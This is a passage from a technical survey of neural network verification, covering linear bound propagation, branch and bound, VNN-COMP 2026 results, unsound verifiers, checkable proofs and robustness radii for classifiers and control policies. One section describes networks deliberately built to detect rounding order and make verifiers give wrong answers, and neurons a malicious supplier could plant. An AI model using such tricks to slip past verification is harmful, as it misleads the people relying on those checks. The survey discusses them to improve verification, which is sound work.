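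Even on 3-SAT, the improvement begins only with inputs too large for any computer to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Other researchers have discussed whether some variant could help with practical problems, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that none will ever beat CDCL, the method of learning from conflicts that NeuralSAT brought to neural networks.

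## Faster verifiers, and how far their answers can be trusted

Reluplex and Marabou search for values that satisfy a network's equations. The fastest verifiers now calculate bounds on the network's output over a whole region of inputs, and divide the region only when the bounds are too loose to settle the query. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform in bulk, and it has cut the time for many queries from hours to seconds. But these verifiers are large programs that use rounded arithmetic, and they usually return an UNSAT answer without a proof that a reader can check.

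### Bounds for a whole region

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, working forward through the layers. In the braking policy, both readings lie between 0 and 1, so the two ReLU inputs, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, each lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU then outputs at most 1, and the score is at most 2.

The true maximum is 1. The interval calculation overshoots because it adds the maxima of the two sums as if they could occur together. Both sums depend on the same x₂, and the first reaches 1 only if x₂ is 0, while the second does so only if x₂ is 1.

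Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each neuron with a linear function instead of a number. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between ℓ and u. If ℓ is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. In both cases it is already linear. Otherwise, the straight line through the two ends of its graph lies above it everywhere in between:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ).

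In the braking policy, ℓ is −1 and u is 1 for both ReLUs, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Putting the two sums in place of z gives

N(x₁, x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5.

This time x₂ cancels out. The remaining error comes from the line, which equals ½ at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. At the reading (1, 0) the second sum is 0, so the bound there is ½ too high.

Lower limits leave more freedom, because any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. The best slope depends on the region. Over the whole box, slope 0 for both ReLUs gives a lower limit of 0, which is exact, while slope 1 gives 2x₁ − 1, which can be as low as −1. In the strip where x₁ is at least 0.8, slope 1 is better, because 2x₁ − 1 is at least 0.6 there. This proves that the agent accelerates at every reading in the strip, whereas slope 0 still shows only that the score is not negative.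 The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes, which are the "alpha" in its name, by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program handles deeper networks by working backwards. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. It then substitutes the previous layer's weights and repeats the process until only the inputs remain. The resulting linear function is largest at a corner of the input box, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner. The lines for each neuron require an ℓ and a u, which the program gets by first applying the same procedure to that neuron. One backward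 pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

### Splitting until the bounds suffice

An upper bound of 1.5 on the braking policy's score does not settle whether the score can reach 1.2. Branch and bound divides the query into parts, bounds the score on each part, discards the parts it has settled and divides the rest again. Smaller parts give tighter bounds because the inputs to the ReLUs vary less, so more of those inputs stay on one side of zero.

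One way to divide the query is to cut the input box. Cutting it at x₂ = 0.5 gives a bound of 1.33 in both halves, which is above 1.2, so neither is settled. Cutting it at x₁ = 0.5 gives 0.67 on the left and 1.33 on the right, which settles the left half. A common rule in alpha-beta-CROWN multiplies the width of the box in each direction by the size of that input's coefficient in the current linear bound, and cuts the input with the largest product. Here the bound is x₁ + ½, so x₂ has coefficient 0 and the rule gives the better cut, on x₁. Two more cuts, at x₁ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.875, leave four pieces with bounds of 0.67, 0.9, 0.97 and 1.11. All are below 1.2, so the answer is UNSAT.

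More cuts of this kind bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. Splitting on the ReLUs instead produces the same three cases as the SMT search, and the bound in each is exactly 1. Only the case with the first ReLU inactive still needs a relaxation, because the second ReLU has not been split there. The relaxation's upper line, (x₁ + x₂)/2, is at most 1.

Splitting a ReLU also adds a condition that can tighten the bounds. If the first ReLU is active, then x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so adding β(x₁ − x₂) to an upper bound leaves it valid for any β ≥ 0. Alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the multipliers β, the "beta" in its name, along with the slopes.

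The search tree is therefore the same kind that Reluplex builds, but the two approaches do different work at each node. A simplex solver makes a series of pivots, each of which depends on the one before. Bound propagation gives a looser answer but applies the same matrix operations to every part of the query. A GPU can process tens of thousands of parts at once, so a verifier can search a much larger tree. Li and colleagues consider the limited use of GPUs and parallel computation a main reason why SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly.

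In practice, a verifier looks for a counterexample first. Alpha-beta-CROWN usually begins with projected gradient descent, which starts from many inputs in the region and repeatedly moves each one toward a violation. If it finds no counterexample, it computes bounds for the whole region, and it splits the problem into smaller ones only if these bounds are inconclusive. It returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

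### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest round, whose results came out in Lisbon in July. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. Each query had a time limit, such as 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu query.

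A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earned none. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored proportionally, so a perfect total was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and two lower-placed ones.

| Tool | Score | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
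| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |

The two leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. This approach now overlaps with SMT solving. NeuralSAT combines clause learning with a solver that computes bounds. Alpha-beta-CROWN derives extra inequalities from the parts of the query it has already settled and uses them to tighten the bounds elsewhere. These inequalities serve much the same purpose as learned clauses.

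Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a minimal baseline that runs a gradient attack and computes linear bounds but does no splitting, so its results give an idea of what splitting contributes. On ACAS Xu, it found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold. This means that most of the proofs for these networks require splitting, although a gradient attack is enough to find most violations.

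ACAS Xu has become easy for verifiers. Alpha-beta-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 queries, and PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 42 in the published results. In 2017, Reluplex averaged nearly an hour and a half per answer on almost the same set. The hardware differs, so better algorithms don't account for all of the speedup.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-place verifier, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines most of the field's established techniques, and Wehbe and Bak think its GPU-based splitting procedure may be new. It received no penalties in the main track, so an AI-written verifier can compete with tools that research groups have developed over many years. The lack of penalties is evidence that its answers are reliable, but tests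 cannot show that it will never return a false UNSAT.

Marabou did not enter the competition in 2026. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) placed it third of eight tools, ahead of NeuralSAT, which came last. It was also missing from the seven tools that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, where NeuralSAT rose to second. Marabou's absence is not evidence of how it would perform now.

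The 2026 competition was also the first large trial of VNN-LIB 2.0, the query language that requires a number type. The old version had no standard parser, so every team wrote its own, and the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. It also could not express properties involving two networks or two runs of the same network. Every benchmark in the main track came in the new format, and most tools could read most of them. Four benchmarks in a smaller second track came only in the new format. Two of these were built on ACAS Xu, and alpha-beta-CROWN answered all 100 queries in those two.

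### Which networks are within reach

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Ladner and colleagues' results for alpha-beta-CROWN show this:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
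| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 36 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |

The tool proved every property of the network with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. It did much worse on transformers about two thousand times smaller. On the traffic-sign networks, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool in the competition proved any property. Difficulty depends on the size of the input region, the operations in the network and how many neurons can change state within the region. Benchmark designers also choose how hard their queries are, and the transformer benchmark, for example, leaves out every query that simple bounds could settle.

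Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are difficult partly because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. A verifier has to bound these products with linear functions as well. If p is at least a and q is at least b, then (p − a)(q − b) cannot be negative, and therefore

pq ≥ bp + aq − ab.

The error of this bound is exactly (p − a)(q − b). If p and q both range from −1 to 1, the error can be as large as 4, although the product always stays between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one.

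Researchers have begun to work on larger transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related bounding method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to try to certify that its next word stays the same under small perturbations. For perturbations of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. This figure depends on a safety multiplier, which the authors raised from 1.5 to 2 because some certificates turned out to be wrong. The change lowered the rate from 54 per cent to 40 per cent, and 450 checks at the higher value found no wrong certificates. Raising a multiplier until no errors appear gives weaker assurance than a proof that none can occur. NeuralSAT's developers have also turned to this kind of model with ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper that Ladner and colleagues cite.

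Even these models are small by current standards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as the GPT-2 version, and some openly released models now have about a trillion. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard programs keep all the weights and coefficients of the linear bounds on a single GPU. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread these over several GPUs. But more memory does not make the bounds tighter. Complete verification is realistic for policies like ACAS Xu, which have few inputs and thousands of parameters, but not for an agent that runs on a large language model.

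### Wrong and unsupported answers

The 2026 competition penalized both wrong verdicts and SAT answers without a valid counterexample, and the published totals do not separate the two. Agate, an unfinished tool by a single developer, received 955 penalties, and its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT received 94, of which 86 were on the safeNLP benchmark and 8 on SoundnessBench. It answered 963 safeNLP queries correctly but scored zero on that benchmark because the penalties outweighed the points.

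The totals also miss errors that nobody noticed. The organisers do not know the right answer to most queries, so when tools disagree, the one that answers SAT has to produce a counterexample. If it succeeds, the tools that answered UNSAT are wrong. A false UNSAT is therefore penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample.

SobolBox evaluates the network at many sample points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and returns UNSAT if the outputs it has found are outside the forbidden range. Its developer describes these UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it returned 115 of them and received full points for each, with no penalties. Another tool, ACT, returned UNSAT on all 200 vision-transformer queries, while alpha-beta-CROWN did so on 123. ACT may have been right every time, but a mistake was unlikely to be exposed because the benchmark's designers had removed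 the queries for which an attack found a counterexample.

Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas with known answers into networks, using a construction like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, so these formulas, which have up to 100 variables, do not trigger the exponential worst case. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. Alpha-beta-CROWN received its only penalty there, on one of 60 queries, although its own team had proposed the benchmark.

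Earlier, in 2024, the alpha-beta-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's competition version gave unsound answers on the vision-transformer benchmark. Marabou passed part of the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where counterexamples should have been possible. A verifier can therefore give wrong answers because of faults in third-party software that its developers cannot inspect.

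ACT has a partial safeguard. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every neuron's value lies within the computed bounds. A single value outside them reveals an error, but passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds hold for every input.

### When a counterexample counts

Running the network on a proposed counterexample does not always settle whether it is valid, because rounding can decide borderline cases. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by no more than a small tolerance, but this loosened the query. Suppose the query asks whether the braking policy's score can reach 1.00005. The true maximum is 1, so the answer is UNSAT, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the reading (1, 0) would pass as a counterexample. The rules could then count one tool as correct for proving the property and another as correct for refuting it.

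Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and compare the output with the forbidden range:

- If the output lies in the forbidden range, the SAT answer is correct, and any tool that answered UNSAT receives a penalty.
- If the output misses the range by at most 0.0001, the SAT answer earns full points but does not count against tools that answered UNSAT.
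- If it misses by more, the SAT answer is wrong.

In the example, a tool that returned (1, 0) would still earn its points, but that counterexample could no longer discredit a correct proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a different version or processor could classify a borderline input differently.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

A proof over the real numbers may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds after every operation. The result can depend on the order of the operations. Suppose a neuron adds 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸. The exact sum is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, and adding from left to right gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. If a policy's action depends on this neuron, the hardware or the software library can determine what the agent does, and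 a proof over the real numbers covers only one of the two outcomes.

The verifier also rounds its calculations. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) warn that a search which repeatedly rearranges many floating-point equations can accumulate enough error to make the verifier unsound. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that attackers can exploit such errors by finding inputs that violate the robustness a complete verifier had certified for trained networks. In the same year, Dániel Zombori and co-workers deliberately built networks that caused a complete verifier to give wrong answers.

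Some tools guard against their own rounding errors. When PyRAT runs on a CPU, for example, it rounds its bounds so that they contain the exact real-number output. In 2025, Attila Szász and co-workers argued that such bounds may still fail to contain the output of the deployed program. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations used to run them and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

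How much this matters for a policy depends on where its weights came from and how much margin the proof leaves. A malicious supplier could plant a neuron like the one above, and a real-number proof would not reveal it. In an ordinary small network, rounding changes the output very little. The proof that the braking policy's score stays below 1.2 leaves a margin of 0.2, while rounding moves the score by less than a millionth. Enlarging a region until the proof only just succeeds increases the risk because it removes the margin.

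### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can make its UNSAT answers checkable by recording why each branch of its search failed. Isac and colleagues added this recording to Marabou. The record is a tree that follows the case splits, and each leaf holds a short argument that its case is impossible. A separate, much simpler program checks the tree, so users need to trust only that program.

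The arguments at the leaves use Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, then there are multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. A solver may need many pivots to find these multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

Take once more the question whether the braking policy's score y can reach 1.2. The network's equations are b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and y = f₁ + f₂, and each active ReLU adds the equation f = b. A certificate could contain these three leaves:

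| Case | What the checker does | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | confirms that b₂ ≤ 1, so f₂ ≤ 1, and uses y = f₁ + f₂ with f₁ = 0 | y ≤ 1 |
| First active, second inactive | adds the equations for b₁, f₁ and y, with f₂ = 0 | y = x₁ − x₂, so y ≤ 1 |
| Both active | adds all five equations | y = 2x₁ − 1, so y ≤ 1 |

Each result contradicts y ≥ 1.2. The step from b₂ ≤ 1 to f₂ ≤ 1 in the first row uses a fact about ReLUs that can't be written as a linear equation. Isac and colleagues record such steps as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows one of a fixed list of rules. The checker also confirms that the tree begins with the original query and that every split covers both states of its ReLU.

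Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, 113 of which Marabou found to be UNSAT. Recording the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took considerably less time than solving the query. The checker accepted the complete proof for 97 of the 113 queries. In the other 16, it rejected 77 leaves out of more than 1.46 million, probably because of rounding errors. cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed each of those 77 cases as UNSAT in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even where its proofs were faulty. The experiment suggests using a fast verifier for most cases and a slower, more exact solver for the few that fail the check.

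Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, and the 5.7 per cent overhead does not include the speed lost as a result. Their certificates also did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins. A proof can be as large as the search tree. No known method always gives short proofs, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory.

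Later work extends the idea to faster techniques. Elboher and colleagues' 2025 method lets a verifier prove the property on a smaller network and adds a proof that the simplification is valid for the original. Duong and colleagues also published a method for generating and checking proofs. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Requiring them would expose an unsupported UNSAT answer even when no other tool could find a counterexample. Rounding in deployment would remain a problem, because these certificates concern equations over the real numbers and the policy runs in floating-point arithmetic.

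## Measuring robustness by the smallest harmful perturbation

Each verdict covers a region of one fixed size. If a verifier checks larger and larger regions around the same input, its answer eventually changes from UNSAT to SAT, unless the network makes the same decision everywhere. The size at which the answer changes is the input's robustness radius, the largest perturbation size within which the network's decision provably stays the same.

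Write f(x) for the decision at x, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ for the largest change to any one coordinate. The radius is then

ρ(x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x′ has ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x) },

where "inf" stands for the lower limit of the harmful sizes. Papers also call this number the pointwise robustness or the critical ε.

In the running example, the braking policy gives the reading (0.4, 0.5) a score of 0, so the agent brakes. If each reading may change by up to ε, the score rises fastest when x₁ increases by ε and x₂ decreases by ε. The score is then 2ε − 0.1, which reaches the threshold of 0.5 at ε = 0.3. This value is the radius, and the decision changes just beyond (0.7, 0.2).

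The result depends on the distance measure. If the size of a perturbation is the sum of the changes to both readings, the nearest input where the decision changes is (0.75, 0.5), at a distance of 0.35, with x₂ unchanged. Most verification work measures distance by the largest single change, because the inputs within a given distance then form a box.

### Finding the radius by bisection

A verifier can find the radius without any formula for it. Suppose we know only that the radius at (0.4, 0.5) lies between 0 and 1. Each query asks whether the agent accelerates anywhere within distance ε, and the next query uses the midpoint of the range that remains:

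| ε | Highest score within ε | Answer | Remaining range for the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | SAT | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | UNSAT | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | SAT | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.525 | SAT | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | 0.4625 | UNSAT | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

Bisection works because each box contains all the smaller ones, so a counterexample in a small box is also in every larger box. Ten queries narrow a range of 1 to less than 0.001. A SAT answer can shrink the range by more than half, because the counterexample's distance becomes the new upper limit and may be less than the tested box's radius. If the first query returned (0.8, 0.5), for example, the upper limit would fall to 0.4.

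Query times are unpredictable, so it helps to run several queries at once. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness distributions in neural network verification*, check two or more perturbation sizes in parallel and cancel any query that another answer has made redundant. For example, an UNSAT answer at the larger size also settles the smaller one. On 12 networks that recognise handwritten digits, running two queries at a time cut the average wait per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, but raised the processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds, about three and a half hours for one radius.

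### Exact distances as a test of attacks and defences

An attack gives only an upper limit on the radius, because a better attack might find a closer counterexample. In research on image classifiers, new attacks kept breaking defences that had withstood the old ones. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used Reluplex to measure distances that no future attack could reduce.

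In one experiment, researchers trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of ten test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network read it as each of the nine other digits, for 90 searches in total. They started each search from a counterexample found by a strong gradient-based attack, then bisected the perturbation size until the remaining gap was below 0.001, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

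Of the 90 searches, 38 finished. In these, the attack's counterexamples lay at an average distance of 0.042, and the closest possible ones at 0.038. The attack overshot by only about 12 per cent on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 per cent below the attack's distance. This happened because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, sometimes after starting in the wrong direction. An attack can therefore estimate a network's average radius fairly well and still badly overstate the radius for a particular input.

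Carlini and colleagues then tested adversarial training, a defence that generates counterexamples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In the 35 searches that finished both with and without the defence, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This proved that the defence did more than block known attacks, at least on those inputs. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the distance fell, by 12.8 per cent on average.

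The factor of 4.2 is probably too high because some searches timed out, and those that finished on the undefended network were mostly ones with a small distance. Over all 90 searches, the closest counterexamples found were at an average distance of 0.061 without the defence and 0.203 with it, a factor of 3.3. Where a search timed out, the distance it found is only an upper limit on the smallest harmful distance.

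The experiment also shows why the choice of distance affects how much computation the search takes. To measure the sum of all pixel changes, Reluplex needs the absolute value of each change, which Carlini and colleagues wrote as |z| = ReLU(2z) − z. That adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that had fewer than 100. With this distance, only 6 of the 90 searches on the undefended network finished.

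### From many radii to one number

A radius belongs to one input, so comparing networks requires some summary over many inputs. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two. Both use a threshold ε, above which a perturbation is too large to matter, and a distribution from which the inputs x come. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε,

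φ(ε) = Pr[ρ(x) ≤ ε],

and the adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs,

μ(ε) = E[ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ ε].

A small μ is the bad case, because it means that the counterexamples lie close to the original inputs.

The braking policy brakes at each of the four readings (0.7, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5), which have radii of 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. With ε = 0.2, the first two count as fragile, so the frequency is 50 per cent and the severity is the average of 0.05 and 0.15, or 0.1.

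Bastani and colleagues searched only the inputs where every ReLU keeps the state it has at x, which can overestimate a radius. At (0.4, 0.5) both ReLUs of the braking policy are inactive, and wherever they stay inactive the score is 0. The search would therefore find no counterexample, and the reading would count as robust at any ε. Any error this causes in the computed frequencies makes them too low.

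Even so, the shortcut found far more fragile inputs than an earlier gradient-based search. The following frequencies are for an MNIST network called LeNet, with a threshold of 20 on the 0-to-255 scale of grey levels:

| Network | Frequency by the earlier search | Frequency by Bastani and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on the earlier search's counterexamples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
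| Retrained on Bastani and colleagues' counterexamples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The network in the second row is the most robust of the three when measured with the earlier search. The more accurate search shows that retraining barely improved its robustness and had only made the network resistant to one method of finding counterexamples. A measure based on a complete verifier is not vulnerable to this kind of overfitting, because it does not depend on the search method.

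Certified accuracy is now the more common summary. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation up to a fixed size ε changes the answer. It takes one query per input, while finding a radius takes about ten.

Bosman and colleagues object that someone has to choose ε in advance, often without knowing what size is realistic, and that inputs with radii just above ε count the same as inputs with radii far above it. Frequency and severity share this weakness. A policy with radii of 0.05, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.22 at the four readings would match the braking policy on both measures at ε = 0.2, although it could tolerate much less disturbance at two of the readings.

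They propose to compare whole distributions of radii instead. For each of the 12 digit networks, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, kept those that the network classified correctly, and located each radius on a grid of 200 sizes from 0.001 to 0.399. For 11 of the networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution under a statistical test, meaning that the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. In such a distribution, most radii are small and a few are very large, so a few very stable inputs can make the average look good. With about 100 images per network, the test would probably miss modest departures from a log-normal distribution. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit one.

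They also found no significant difference between radii on training images and radii on test images, so a sample of familiar inputs may be a fair guide to new ones of the same kind. Images that were easy to disturb on one network tended to be easy to disturb on others, but there were exceptions, so radii measured on one network cannot replace measurements on another.

### What timeouts do to the measure

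When a verifier times out, it has not shown whether the input is robust. Bosman and colleagues therefore record the largest perturbation size at which robustness was proved, which is always a valid lower limit on the smallest harmful perturbation. On the 12 networks that classify digits, timeouts and other failures left the gap between this limit and the smallest size known to be harmful wider than the grid spacing for only 61 of 2,301 inputs. For larger networks that classify photographs or traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions.

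Certified accuracy counts a timeout as a failure, so it can rank a less robust network above a more robust one. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark of six image classifiers, all trained with methods designed to make certification easier. Alpha-beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the robust accuracy each network would have if every unresolved image were robust.

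| Images and ε | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

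CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs, and 2/255 means that each colour value may change by up to two steps out of 255. At that size, the wide network has a certified accuracy almost six percentage points lower than the standard one's. But its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent, and the standard network's from 66.04 to 72.62 per cent, so the wide network may be more robust. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so certified accuracy does not establish which network is more robust in any of the three.

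More computing time would narrow the ranges, but the wide network's 1,433 timeouts at 2/255 already took more than 16 days of computing. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) likewise treats the certified share as the lower end of an interval and aims to narrow it. Anyone who reports certified accuracy can also give the upper end by stating the number of timeouts.

### Measuring policies

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to this question in 2017, and their results are probably the first verified radii for a policy. They chose five arbitrary inputs to one of the ACAS Xu networks and tested each with perturbations of five sizes from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the inputs, the advisory provably stayed the same at every size, so the radius is at least 0.1. At the other two, the solver proved that the advisory stayed the same within 0.025 but found a different one within 0.05. Larger sizes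 took much longer to check. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for 0.01 and four hours for 0.1.

Five inputs are too few to characterise the network, and Katz and colleagues drew no overall conclusion from them. They expected radii to vary between inputs and thought engineers would have to set a separate acceptable minimum for each.

A single perturbation radius is harder to apply to policies than to image classifiers, because a policy's inputs come in different units. In the raw units of ACAS Xu, a change of 0.1 is just over an inch of distance to the intruder but almost six degrees of heading. Engineers can rescale the inputs, but the radius then depends on the scale they choose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) instead gives each input its own limit, so that the region can match the known error of each sensor.

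Most policies also lack a test set with correct answers. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) instead uses the states that the agent meets while it runs. Its action certification rate is the share of these states in which provably no perturbation within ε can change the agent's action. The experiments trained each agent on one of four Atari games for six million frames and averaged the results over 50 episodes. For some agents, training included an additional penalty that discourages the action from changing near each state. This penalty is computed from the same kind of bounds that verifiers use. For the most robust of these agents, an attack with 50 gradient steps per observation lowered the reward no further than one with 10.

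Unlike a measure computed on arbitrary inputs, the action certification rate gives more weight to states that come up often. But it can count a bad action as a success, which certified accuracy does not.

Lütjens and colleagues use certification to choose actions rather than evaluate them. Their agent's deep Q-network estimates the return of each action. Because the observation may be wrong by up to ε, the true state could be anywhere in a box around it. At every step, the agent computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's estimated return over that box and takes the action with the highest bound. Suppose going straight has an estimated return of 0.9 at the observed state but could fall to 0.1 within the box, while swerving has an estimated return of 0.8 and never falls below 0.6. An ordinary agent would go straight because 0.9 is the higher estimate, but this one would swerve. Complete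 verification would be too slow to repeat at every step, so the agent uses linear bounds computed in a single pass.

They tested the method in a simulation where a robot moving at one metre per second picks one of 11 headings to get past another agent. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -0.25 for a collision. Random noise or an attack shifted the other agent's observed position. With each data point averaged over 500 episodes, collisions fell as the programmed ε increased, under both noise and attack. The method also helped in a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart.

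A follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a certificate that bounds how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one. In the example, if going straight is worth at most 0.95 throughout the box and swerving is worth at least 0.6, then swerving is worth at most 0.35 less than going straight.

These bounds all concern the network's own estimates, which Lütjens and colleagues assume training has made correct. If the network overrates a dangerous action, the calculation proves only that the network will keep overrating it under small perturbations. More recent work, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, has focused on the reward of whole runs instead of single actions.

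### When the radius misleads

A policy that always brakes has an unlimited radius at every reading and an action certification rate of 100 per cent at any ε. It is as robust as a policy can be by these measures, although the vehicle never moves. A policy that always accelerates would get the same scores. Certified accuracy largely avoids this problem for image classifiers because it counts only correct answers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 10 per cent.

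This objection also applies to policies that are not constant, since any measure that rewards large radii favours the policy that changes its action less often. The smallest radius over a whole connected region is no use as a measure, because every policy that uses two different actions there has states with radii arbitrarily close to zero. If every state in the region had a radius of at least some r above zero, no step shorter than r could change the action. A chain of such steps connects any two states, so the action would be the same throughout the region.

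A policy can also have a large radius where its action is wrong. The braking policy wrongly accelerates at (1, 0) with a radius of 0.25 and correctly brakes at (0.6, 0.5) with a radius of only 0.15, so someone who ranked the two decisions by radius would trust the wrong one more.

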